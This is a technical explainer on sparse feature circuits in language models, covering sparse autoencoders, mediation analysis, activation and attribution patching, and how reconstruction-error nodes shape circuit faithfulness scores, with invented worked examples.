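# Sparse feature circuits and the role of reconstruction error in mediation analysis

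## What are features, mediators and reconstruction errors?

A sparse feature circuit is a causal graph that explains one behaviour of a language model. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that people can usually name, such as one that is active on plural nouns. Its edges show which features influence which others between the input text and the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) introduced the method on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the model's internal vectors but never reproduce them exactly. The graph also includes what the autoencoders miss, as nodes that people can't interpret. A circuit therefore explains a behaviour only in part, and how much it explains depends on what passes through those nodes.

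### Activations and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The teacher" a competent model gives "is" a much higher probability than "are"; after "The teachers" it is the other way round. Marks and colleagues use this pair of inputs to define their terms. It makes a good running example, because the two inputs differ in nothing except the number of the noun. One quantity sums up the behaviour:

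$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

It is negative when the model favours "is" and positive when it favours "are".

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it. Within a layer, the attention block moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as a passive channel between these parts. An activation is the vector at one token position in an attention output, an MLP output, or the residual stream after some layer.

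The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position, which in the running example is the noun. In a longer subject such as "The teachers near the car", attention has to move the information that "teachers" is plural to the position of "car".

These vectors must encode the difference between singular and plural somewhere, since the output depends on it. Looking for it in a single neuron, that is, one coordinate of an activation, seldom works because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no visible connection. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that is active on capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which has no sensible label. The usual explanation is superposition. An activation with n coordinates can represent many more than n concepts if each concept has its own direction,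 at an angle to the coordinate axes, and only a few concepts are active at a time. On that account, "plural" is spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder and its remainder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to look for such directions without deciding beforehand what they should mean. It is a network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

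$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a fixed unit vector. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the current token; it is never negative, and it is zero for nearly all features. The vector b is a constant. Together these terms form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is $x - \hat{x}$, so the equation holds exactly for every activation, however poorly the dictionary reconstructs it. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 features for every coordinate of the activation, and the pretrained ones they used for Gemma-2-2B have eight.

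People name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and by checking which next tokens it makes more likely. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate features and neurons from Pythia-70M, the raters found the features significantly easier to interpret. In the researchers' circuits for verb agreement, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. For the teacher pair, a plural-noun feature might have a strength of zero on "teacher" and well above zero on "teachers".

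Why is there an error at all? In its common form, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the rate of exchange between them. A dictionary with no error is easy to build. Take the axis of every neuron, once in the positive direction and once in the negative, and let the strengths be the sizes of the coordinates. This dictionary reproduces every activation perfectly and is useless, since its features are the old neurons, with nearly all of them active at once. Sparsity is what pushes training towards directions that people can name, and sparsity costs accuracy: a handful of dictionary entries can come near a vector with hundreds of coordinates, but in general they will not hit it.

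*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the penalty also shrinks feature strengths, so even a well-chosen feature can come out too weak. Some later designs separate the choice of features from the estimate of their strength, and others keep a fixed number of features per token, but both kinds still leave a remainder.

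A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of reconstructing a single vector. Its error term is the layer's true output minus this prediction.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A feature may be active on every plural noun and still have no influence on the verb. To test for influence, researchers use mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and statistics. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, examined how to separate the direct effect of an exposure on a disease from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. They showed that a trial that randomises only the exposure cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

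Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then gave definitions that apply to nonlinear systems and to chosen sets of causal paths. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease, so the drug's total effect on the disease includes the effect of the aspirin.

The definitions rest on intervention. Pearl writes do(X = x) for the act of setting a variable X to the value x from outside, after which everything downstream of X responds. In a language model the input takes the place of the drug, some internal node z takes the place of the aspirin, and m takes the place of the patient's health. For the change from "The teacher" to "The teachers":

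- The total effect is the change in m when one changes the input and lets everything else follow.
- The direct effect is the change in m when one changes the input but holds z at the value it had under "The teacher".
- The indirect effect is the change in m when one leaves the input at "The teacher" and sets z to the value it would have under "The teachers".

The indirect effect is hard to measure in a patient. It depends on what would happen if he went untreated but took exactly as much aspirin as he would have taken under treatment, and nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought the method to language models, points out that a model can be run on the same input under any intervention and the outputs compared.

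They applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using sentences such as "The nurse said that". Their mediators were neurons and attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. The effects were concentrated in a small number of these mediators. In the small version of GPT-2, on one of their datasets, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

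### Patching one node

Activation patching is the standard procedure for measuring an indirect effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs of the model. The experimenter runs the model once on each of two inputs, then repeats one of those runs, replacing a single activation with its stored value from the other input. Zhang and Nanda copy values from the clean run into the run on the altered input. Marks and colleagues do the opposite, copying a value from "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher".

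The table follows the second convention and uses invented values of m (in natural logarithms) for a node z. Its last row is an extra run, needed to compute the direct effect.

| Input | Value of node z | m |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | its own | −2.3 |
| The teachers | its own | +2.3 |
| The teacher | from "The teachers" | −1.3 |
| The teachers | from "The teacher" | +1.8 |

The total effect is 2.3 − (−2.3) = 4.6. Patching the node moves m from −2.3 to −1.3, an indirect effect of 1.0. The model still gives "is" the higher probability, though by a smaller margin, so this node carries some of the information about number and other nodes must carry more. Zhang and Nanda divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which here gives about 0.22.

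They also recommend two choices that the teacher pair satisfies. One is to replace a word with a related word instead of adding random noise to the input, because noise may put the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The other is to measure a difference between logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, because measuring a probability alone can miss components that work against the right answer. The metric m is such a difference, because the log-probabilities of two tokens differ by exactly as much as their logits.

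The direct effect in the table is 1.8 − (−2.3) = 4.1. Adding the indirect effect of 1.0 gives 5.1, which is more than the total effect of 4.6. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems, but they need not in nonlinear ones. In general, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from "The teachers" back to "The teacher", which here is 1.0 − (−3.6) = 4.6. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total for gender bias, and they called this surprising in a nonlinear model.

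This is not guaranteed elsewhere. The indirect effects of separate nodes also overlap whenever one node lies downstream of another, so they can't safely be read as percentages of a whole. A small effect also doesn't prove that a node plays no role, since Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which other attention heads compensated for the ones that researchers had disabled.

When there is no second input to copy a value from, one can instead ablate the node by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation). If the dataset has as many singular nouns as plural ones, the mean of a plural-noun feature lies between its two usual values, so mean ablation removes the information about whether the noun was singular or plural and keeps what all the inputs have in common. Marks and colleagues use mean ablation to test their agreement circuits, where they have paired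 sentences, and zero ablation where they have only single inputs.

### Circuits, and the part without a name

A circuit is the sub-network of a model's computation graph that implements some behaviour. To find one, Marks and colleagues estimate the indirect effect of every node and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and calculating the share of the model's performance that remains, where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

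A node in such a graph can be as small as a single feature. Patching feature $i$ replaces its strength $f_i$ with the value $f_i'$ from the other input. This adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,v_i$ to the activation and leaves the other features and the error term unchanged.

The teacher pair makes it possible to see exactly where that error term sits. Both inputs begin with "The", and information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "The" are identical in both runs. If each noun is a single token, everything that differs between the runs is at the noun. Overwrite the whole residual stream there, after any layer, with its value from "The teachers", and from that point on the run is the same as the run on "The teachers". The indirect effect of that one vector equals the total effect. Now write x for the old vector and x′ for the new one, and apply the SAE equation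 to both:

$$x' - x = \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,v_i + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$$

The constant b cancels. All of the influence that the noun's number has on the verb passes through the right-hand side of this equation. We can look up each feature in the sum over i and say what it stands for. We cannot do the same for the difference between the error terms. An error term has as many coordinates as the activation and its direction changes from token to token, so there is no fixed direction to name and no single strength by which to rank example texts. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the error nodes in their circuits directly and labelled them by their position or by the group of features around them. However, the later layers receive x′ as one vector, in which the features and the error term are not separated, and a change in the error term can shift the odds of "is" and "are" just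 as a change in a feature can.

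## How does the reconstruction error become a mediator in a circuit?

The simplest way to deal with the error term would be to throw it away: run the model on the reconstructions and explain whatever comes out. But the circuit would then explain a different network, one whose layers all receive slightly wrong vectors. Marks and colleagues keep the error terms and treat them as nodes, subject to the same estimates and thresholds as the features. Their algorithm has five steps:

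1. Rewrite each activation inside the running model as a sum of features and an error term, without changing its value.
2. Run the model on both inputs and store the value of every node.
3. Estimate the indirect effect of every node on the metric m.
4. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.
5. Estimate the effects of the edges between those nodes, and keep the edges that exceed a threshold of their own.

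### Splicing the dictionary into the model

Call any place in the model that has its own dictionary a site. In Pythia-70M the sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer, plus the embeddings. At each site the algorithm computes the feature strengths and the error term, then overwrites the activation:

$$x \leftarrow \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

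The right-hand side equals x, so the splice changes the computation graph without changing the model's output. Before the splice, the later layers depended on x as one variable. Now they depend on many variables that add up to x, and the experimenter can intervene on any of them, including ε.

Pythia-70M has six layers and therefore 19 sites. Each site's dictionary has 32,768 features, so every token position has about 620,000 features and 19 error terms. Most features are zero on any given token. The averages that Marks and colleagues report for their dictionaries add up to about 1,900 active features per position.

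### Estimating the effects

Exact activation patching needs one run of the model for each node. A feature that is zero on both inputs needs no run, but each pair of sentences would still require thousands of runs per token position. Larger models require far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study of faster methods, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

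Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate. Take "The teacher" as the clean input and "The teachers" as the patch input, and mark values from the patch input with a prime. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation x on the clean input, which is a vector that gives the rate at which m changes when each coordinate of x changes. The estimates at that site are:

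$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(f_i) = (g \cdot v_i)\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(\varepsilon) = g \cdot (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$$

The same g appears in both lines. A small increase in $f_i$ moves x along $v_i$, so only the component of g along $v_i$ matters. A small change in the error term changes x by the same amount. For every node in the model, two forward passes provide the stored values and one backward pass provides the gradients.

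A gradient describes m only near the clean value, and the patched value may be far away. Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients in their experiments, which average the gradient over several points on the way from one value to the other:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\Big|_{\alpha a + (1-\alpha)a'} \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here a is any node, N is 10, and α takes the values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. To see the benefit, suppose that m = a² and that patching moves a from 0 to 2. The true effect is 4. The gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. The ten gradients average 2.2, which gives an estimate of 4.4. The method can process nodes in parallel only if none lies downstream of another, so the extra computation it needs grows with N and with the depth of the model.

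When there is only one input, the algorithm uses zero in place of the patched value. This switches a feature off, or, for an error term, leaves the model with only the reconstruction at that site. The result for an error term therefore estimates how much m would change if the later layers received only what the dictionary captured.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects for both features and error terms, using 30 inputs from one of their agreement tasks. Attribution patching was accurate at most sites, but it underestimated effects in the layer-0 MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates. A change that early passes through the nonlinearities of almost the whole model, and each of them can make a linear estimate less accurate.

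Kramár and colleagues, who studied larger components and neurons rather than dictionary features, trace missed effects to two causes, one of which is saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change in its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when the full change would redirect the attention.

The other problem is cancellation, which can occur when a node influences the output along several paths with opposite signs. Suppose one path contributes +1.00 and another −0.90, for a true effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate puts the second path at −0.99, a 10% error, the estimated effect drops to 0.01 and the node looks negligible. Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and with cancellation by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of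 the resulting estimates. They also recommend checking the top-ranked nodes with activation patching, which removes false positives but can't recover a node ranked near the bottom. They therefore patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical bound on what the ranking may have missed.

### Why the error term needs a stop-gradient

In practice, the software library PyTorch computes the gradients by recording every operation in the forward pass and then applying the chain rule backwards through the record. Splicing in the dictionary the obvious way gives every feature a gradient of exactly zero.

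The reason lies in how the program obtains the error term. It first computes the reconstruction, then subtracts it from the original activation, and then adds the two together again. Write $x^u$ for the activation upstream of the splice and $x^d$ for the reassembled one downstream:

$$x^d = \hat{x} + (x^u - \hat{x})$$

If the strength of one feature increases by 0.1, the first $\hat{x}$ changes by $0.1\,v_i$, the second $\hat{x}$, which is subtracted, changes by the same amount, and $x^d$ stays the same. The library correctly computes that nothing would happen if the dictionary reconstructed the same activation differently, because the error term would make up the difference.

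Mediation analysis instead measures how m responds when the feature $f_i$ changes and the error term ε stays fixed. Marks and colleagues therefore apply a stop-gradient to ε, which treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The minus sign then has no effect, and the feature receives the gradient $g \cdot v_i$ given by the formula above.

Nodes in earlier layers influence m through $x^u$, but this repair freezes the error term, so $x^u$ can affect $x^d$ only through the dictionary's features. An early node that acts through the part of x that the dictionary misses would then seem to have no influence at this site. For example, if the dictionary's only feature is the direction (1, 0), with a strength equal to the first coordinate of x, a gradient of (1, 0.5) at $x^d$ would become (1, 0) at $x^u$, because the second coordinate lies entirely in the error term.

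$x^d$ and $x^u$ are the same vector for every input, so their gradients must also be the same. Marks and colleagues enforce this with a pass-through gradient, which replaces the gradient at $x^u$ with the gradient at $x^d$ during the backward pass. The attribution for earlier nodes then includes all their effects, even those that pass through later error terms.

One can avoid both tricks by running the model without any splice and computing the ordinary gradient $g$ at each site. The gradient for feature $i$ is then $g \cdot v_i$, and the error gradient is $g$ itself. Marks and colleagues mention this method but do not use it.

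### Choosing the nodes

The algorithm next averages each node's estimated effect over the dataset and keeps the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. If all the sentences follow one template, so that the subject is always at the same position, the algorithm treats the same feature at the noun and at the verb as separate nodes. Otherwise it sums each node's effects over all positions before averaging, so each feature and each site's error term appears in the circuit once, even though the error term is a different vector at every position.

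Marks and colleagues chose the thresholds for their published circuits by hand to keep the graphs small enough to annotate. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", the node threshold was 0.1 and the edge threshold 0.01. For simple agreement in Gemma-2-2B, they were 0.5 and 0.05. The relative-clause circuit from their 2025 conference talk includes more than a dozen error nodes, alongside features with names such as "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verb forms". The error nodes' labels give only a position and a site. For example, "5, resid_4/ε" is the error term of the layer-4 residual stream at "hate".

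Marks and colleagues average the signed effects and then take the absolute value, so a node that raises m on half of the sentence pairs and lowers it on the other half gets a score near zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value first to avoid this cancellation. Error terms may be more prone to it than features, because an error term's direction can change from one sentence to the next, while a feature's direction is fixed.

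*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes an algorithm that chooses nodes by learning a yes-or-no mask over the features instead of applying a threshold, and claims that this works significantly better than ranking the features by attribution patching or integrated gradients.

### Edges into error nodes

The edges of the graph show how one node influences another. Marks and colleagues define the effect of an edge from u to d as the change in the metric m when, on the clean input, d is set to the value it would have if u were patched and every node between them kept its clean value. Fixing the nodes in between isolates the direct link. For example, a feature in the residual stream after layer 2 can affect the stream after layer 3 directly, because the stream carries it forward, or through layer 3's attention and MLP. Those indirect paths have their own edges.

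The estimate multiplies three quantities:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u' - u)$$

They are the sensitivity of m to d, the sensitivity of d to u with the nodes in between held constant, and the change in u.

An error term can be at either end of an edge. It affects later nodes because it is part of the activation that they receive. Earlier nodes can also affect it. If an upstream feature changes a later activation x, the dictionary at that site represents part of the change in its feature strengths, and the error term contains the rest. Suppose that patching the upstream feature would change x by (1, 1), that the dictionary again has the single feature (1, 0), and that m has the gradient (1, 0.5) with respect to x. The later feature increases by 1, so the edge to it has an effect of 1. The error term changes by (0, 1), so the edge to it has an effect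 of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.01, both edges stay in the graph.

Marks and colleagues need only the error term's combined effect on m, so they can compute an edge from u into an error node with two backward passes. The first gives the gradient of m with respect to the error term. They treat this gradient as a fixed list of weights and form the weighted sum of the error's coordinates. This sum is a single number, so one more backward pass shows how it depends on u. Computing how each coordinate depends on u would instead take one backward pass per coordinate. The error term has as many coordinates as the activation, so that would be 512 passes in Pythia-70M.

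With these edges, the graph can show one named feature influencing another through an error node. For example, a plural-noun feature in an early layer might affect a verb-form feature in a late layer this way. We then know that the influence exists and how strong it is, but not what form it takes at the error node.

### How the effect divides at one site

At any single site, the node estimates add up neatly. The previous section split the change in an activation into a change in the features and a change in the error term. Multiplying both sides by g gives

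$$g \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)\,\Delta f_i + g \cdot \Delta\varepsilon$$

where Δ stands for the patched value minus the clean value. The left-hand side is the first-order effect of replacing the entire activation. It depends on the model and the two inputs but not on any dictionary. On the right, the sum is the part that passes through features and the last term is the part that passes through the error.

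The quality of the reconstruction is a poor guide to how the effect divides between the features and the error term. In a small example, the activation has two coordinates, with a clean value of (2, 1) and a patched value of (5, 3). The dictionary has one feature, v = (1, 0), and no constant, so the feature's strength goes from 2 to 5 and the error term goes from (0, 1) to (0, 3). If m has the gradient (1, 0.5), the feature contributes 3 and the error contributes 1, a quarter of the total of 4. If the gradient is instead (0.2, 1), the feature contributes 0.6 and the error contributes 2, which is 77 per cent of the total of 2.6.

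The two cases have the same dictionary, activations and reconstructions, and differ only in how strongly the later layers respond to each coordinate. SAE training can't take this difference into account, because its loss penalises errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. Later layers may therefore respond strongly to a small error term and not at all to a large one, depending on its direction.

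The dictionary also matters. If we replace the feature with v = (0.6, 0.8) and again choose the strength that brings the reconstruction closest to x, the strength rises from 2 to 5.4.

| Feature direction | Gradient of m | Through the feature | Through the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.2, 1) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.5) | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
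| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.2, 1) | 3.1 | −0.5 | 2.6 |

The totals are the same in every row, but the split between the feature and the error term changes. In the last row, the feature alone would change m by more than the total effect, and the error term offsets the excess, so "the share of the effect that passes through the error" no longer has a clear meaning.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) show in *Decoding Dark Matter* how much a circuit can depend on the dictionary. They used this method to build two circuits for a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies, one with general dictionaries and one with dictionaries they had trained further on similar text. Both circuits used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, but the second was much larger because features for gendered names, pronouns and professions had newly become active. Some of the information in those features may well have passed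 through error nodes in the first circuit.

The sum holds only within one site because the effects of nodes in different layers overlap. For example, changing the error term in the layer-2 residual stream also changes the features and the error term after layer 3.

### When features and errors interact

The neat sum also relies on linearity, and the later layers are not linear. Let f be the strength of one feature and e the size of the error term along one fixed direction, and suppose that

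$$m = f + 0.5e + 0.1fe$$

The last term gives the feature more influence when the error is large. Patching moves f from 2 to 5 and e from 1 to 3, as in the example above. The metric rises from 2.7 to 8.0, a total effect of 5.3.

Patch the feature alone and m rises by 3.3. Patch the error alone and it rises by 1.4. Together that makes 4.7, and the missing 0.6 appears only when both change:

$$5.3 = 3.3 + 1.4 + 0.6$$

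The 0.6 is an interaction that belongs equally to the feature and the error. If the error is patched first and the feature second, the error is credited with 1.4, or 26 per cent of the total. The opposite order gives the error 2.0, or 38 per cent, and splitting the interaction evenly gives it 32 per cent. All three figures correctly describe the same model, so a claim about the errors' share of an effect is incomplete without the convention used to calculate it.

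The choice of estimator can hide such a convention. Because m is linear in each variable separately, attribution patching gives exactly 3.3 for the feature and 1.4 for the error here, and it leaves out the interaction. Integrated gradients give the same values if each variable moves while the other stays at its clean value. If both variables move together, the method splits the interaction between them, and with ten interpolation points it gives about 3.6 for the feature and 1.7 for the error. A real site has about a hundred active features on average, each of which may interact with the error term and with the other features.

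### An unusual kind of mediator

An error node is also larger than a feature node. A feature's activation is a single number, while the error term has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and roughly two thousand in Gemma-2-2B, but each is one node in the circuit. Marks and colleagues call their error nodes coarse-grained and accept that comparing them with single neurons is unfair.

Scoring the error term as a single node affects which nodes pass the threshold. If a dictionary misses twenty meaningful directions, each with an effect of 0.02 on m, they would all fall below a threshold of 0.1 as separate features. Inside the error term, their effects add up to 0.4, so the error node enters the circuit. Effects can also cancel: if the error term contains one direction with an effect of +0.5 and another with −0.5, its estimated effect is zero and the node drops out, even though a better dictionary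 would have found two important features. One could score each coordinate of the error term separately, but these coordinates are the neuron-like axes that dictionaries were meant to replace, and nobody could say what each one represents.

Changing one node while holding the rest fixed is also peculiar here. In Pearl's example, a patient can take either the drug or the aspirin without the other. Features and error terms don't vary independently in this way, because the program computes them all from the same activation x, which the input determines. In the two-coordinate example, the model produced the activations (2, 1) and (5, 3). Patching the feature gives (5, 1), which takes its first coordinate from one sentence and its second from the other. The model may never produce anything like (5, 1) on any text, so its later layers may not have learned a sensible response to it.

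Patching a single neuron also creates mixtures of this sort, as does patching one feature while the other features keep their values. The error term adds a mismatch with the dictionary itself. Suppose an experimenter raises the strength of a feature by 3, holds the error term fixed, and runs the resulting activation through the same SAE. The computed strength will not necessarily rise by 3. The encoder, which computes the strengths, might respond to only 80 per cent of a movement along $v_i$, giving a rise of 2.4. Other features that overlap with $v_i$ might also change, and whatever they did not absorb would appear in the error term that the experimenter had meant to hold fixed. In that case, the intervention changed the feature and not the error, but the SAE's decomposition of the activation that the later layers receive would show different changes.

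## How do error nodes enter the faithfulness score?

An indirect effect measures the influence of a single node. Because nodes overlap and interact, a set of nodes with large indirect effects may still fail to reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. The faithfulness score tests the whole set by ablating everything outside it. The experimenter must decide how to treat the error nodes in this test, and that decision can change the score severalfold even when the features stay the same.

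### The formula

Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(C) is the metric averaged over a dataset when every node outside C has its mean value. M is the full model with nothing ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the performance that remains when every node has its mean value. The score only makes sense if a higher m always means a better answer, so m is now the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, whichever is plural.

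The means are computed separately for each token position, so an ablated node at the noun takes its average value at nouns. If half of the subjects are singular and half plural, the empty circuit has no information about which verb is correct, so m(∅) should be near zero. Subtracting m(∅) removes whatever part of the score comes from the template alone.

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some nodes make the correct answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them may outperform the full model and score above 1.

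Marks and colleagues calculate the score on held-out sentence pairs. Nodes in the early layers mostly process particular words, and the held-out pairs contain different ones, so the evaluation leaves out the first third of the circuit. The scores therefore don't test whether a circuit needs the early layers' error terms. The small graphs they annotated for agreement across a relative clause each score only 0.21, with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B.

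### Selecting, keeping and removing errors

In the main version of the score, error nodes follow the same rule as features, so an error node below the threshold takes its mean value. Marks and colleagues also report the score after removing all error nodes from the circuit, and after removing only the attention and MLP error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors did far more harm, which makes sense because doing so can damage information from every earlier layer.

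Mean ablation and zero ablation remove an error term in different ways. Suppose the error term at some site is (0, 1) on one input and (0, 3) on the other. Mean ablation sets it to (0, 2) on both, which keeps what the dictionary misses on average and removes only the variation between inputs. Zero ablation sets it to (0, 0) on both, which removes both the average and the variation. The definition above implies mean ablation.

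A more lenient convention keeps every error term, whether or not its effect passed the threshold, and ablates only features. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, do this when they test feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B. They splice an SAE into the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, set chosen features to zero and leave the error terms alone. They ablate the circuit itself and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of features of the same size, again keeping the error terms, rather than computing the faithfulness ratio.

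Excluding error nodes can also make a comparison between two methods fairer. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, find feature circuits by sparse linear regression on recorded activations, without any interventions. They tested the circuits on GPT-2 small, using a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Because their circuits contain only features from the outputs of whole layers, they removed the error nodes and the attention and MLP dictionaries from the intervention-based method they used for comparison. The two methods then scored about equally well on faithfulness and circuit completeness.

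Yin and colleagues do not specify whether an excluded error is set to a fixed value or stays in the activation without counting as a node. If excluded errors stay, they help both methods without adding to the node count, and if they are fixed, they help neither. Either way, the comparison between the two ways of choosing features is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about how much of the behaviour the features explain.

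Another option is to remove the errors from the full model, so that m(M) is the performance of a model that runs on reconstructions alone. The score then measures how much of that performance the circuit keeps, rather than how much of the original model's.

### The same features under each convention

The following numbers are invented. The circuit contains the same features in every row.

| Treatment of the errors | m(C) | m(∅) | m(M) | Score |
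|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected like features | 4.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| All kept in the circuit | 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| All kept, in the empty circuit too | 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Attention and MLP errors ablated | 3.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |
| All ablated in the circuit | 2.0 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| All ablated, in the full model too | 2.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

The highest score, 0.90, includes a large contribution that does not come from the features. With every error in place and every feature ablated, m is already 3, so a circuit with no features would score 0.50. If the empty circuit also keeps its errors, the score counts only the features' increase in m from 3 to 4.6, out of a possible increase from 3 to 5, which gives 0.80. Selecting the errors also gives 0.80 here, but only by coincidence, because that score credits the features and the selected errors together.

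The scores of 0.25 and 0.67 describe the same run. A model that uses all the features but none of the errors reaches 2.5, which is 0.375 on the scale of the original model, and multiplying 0.67 by 0.375 gives 0.25. The 0.67 measures only how well the circuit summarises the dictionaries. A paper that reports it alone leaves out the 0.375, which measures how well the dictionaries summarise the model.

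That factor can be very small. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the errors of many SAEs in one model add up until they "all but destroy model performance". The model's performance without the error nodes is then close to m(∅), so a ratio that divides by the difference between the two means little.

Error nodes solve this problem, but the same post objects that they leak information the sparse features do not contain, and so create a bad incentive. Without error nodes, a better SAE produces a more faithful circuit for a given number of nodes. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error term, but a circuit with error nodes can still use it.

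In the extreme case, a dictionary's features are never active, so each error term contains the whole activation, apart from a constant. In Pythia-70M, a circuit that keeps the 19 error nodes at every token position would then score exactly 1 with few nodes, but it would explain nothing. Reporting a second score, with the error nodes ablated, exposes such a circuit.

### Recomputed or frozen errors

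"Keeping" an error node can mean recomputing the error or freezing it. Suppose a circuit contains an error node in a late layer but leaves out a feature in an early one. Setting the early feature to its mean value changes the late activation. The experimenter can then recompute the late error by running the SAE on the changed activation and subtracting the new reconstruction from it, or freeze the error by storing its clean-run value and adding back that same vector.

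A small invented example shows the difference. An early feature has strength h, which is 4 on this input and 2 on average. The late activation is (h, 0.5h), and the late dictionary has one feature, (1, 0). The metric m is the first coordinate plus half of the second. In the full model, the late activation is (4, 2), so m is 5. When everything is set to its mean, the late activation is (2, 1), so m is 2.5. The circuit in this example contains only the late error node.

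| Late error | Late activation | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed, (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Frozen, (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 3.0 | 0.20 |

All the information about this input comes from the early feature, which is outside the circuit, so the circuit should score zero. Recomputing the error gives that result because the recomputed error responds to changes in its causes, as a mediator should. The frozen error still reflects h = 4, even though h has been set to 2. It therefore acts as an extra input, reinserting information from the clean run that no path inside the circuit could have delivered.

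This can happen more often when there are more sites. With the useless dictionary above, a single frozen error at the last token position after the last layer would restore the clean output. If errors were recomputed, the circuit would also need the whole chain of nodes leading up to that error.

Recomputing has a drawback too. Ablation can produce activations unlike any in the SAE's training data, which the SAE may reconstruct badly. The error node then carries a larger part of the activation during the test than in ordinary use.

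Marks and colleagues do not specify in their definition whether errors are recomputed or held fixed during ablation. Read literally, the definition sets only the nodes outside the circuit to fixed values, so the error nodes inside it would respond to the ablations, as recomputed errors do. Li and Subramani compute each error on the clean input and hold it fixed while they ablate features. On their prompts, the SAEs leave between 6 per cent (at layer 0) and 53 per cent (at layer 22) of the variance unexplained, so the fixed errors are far from negligible. Each one restores part of what the ablation removed, which could make a circuit look less important than it is.

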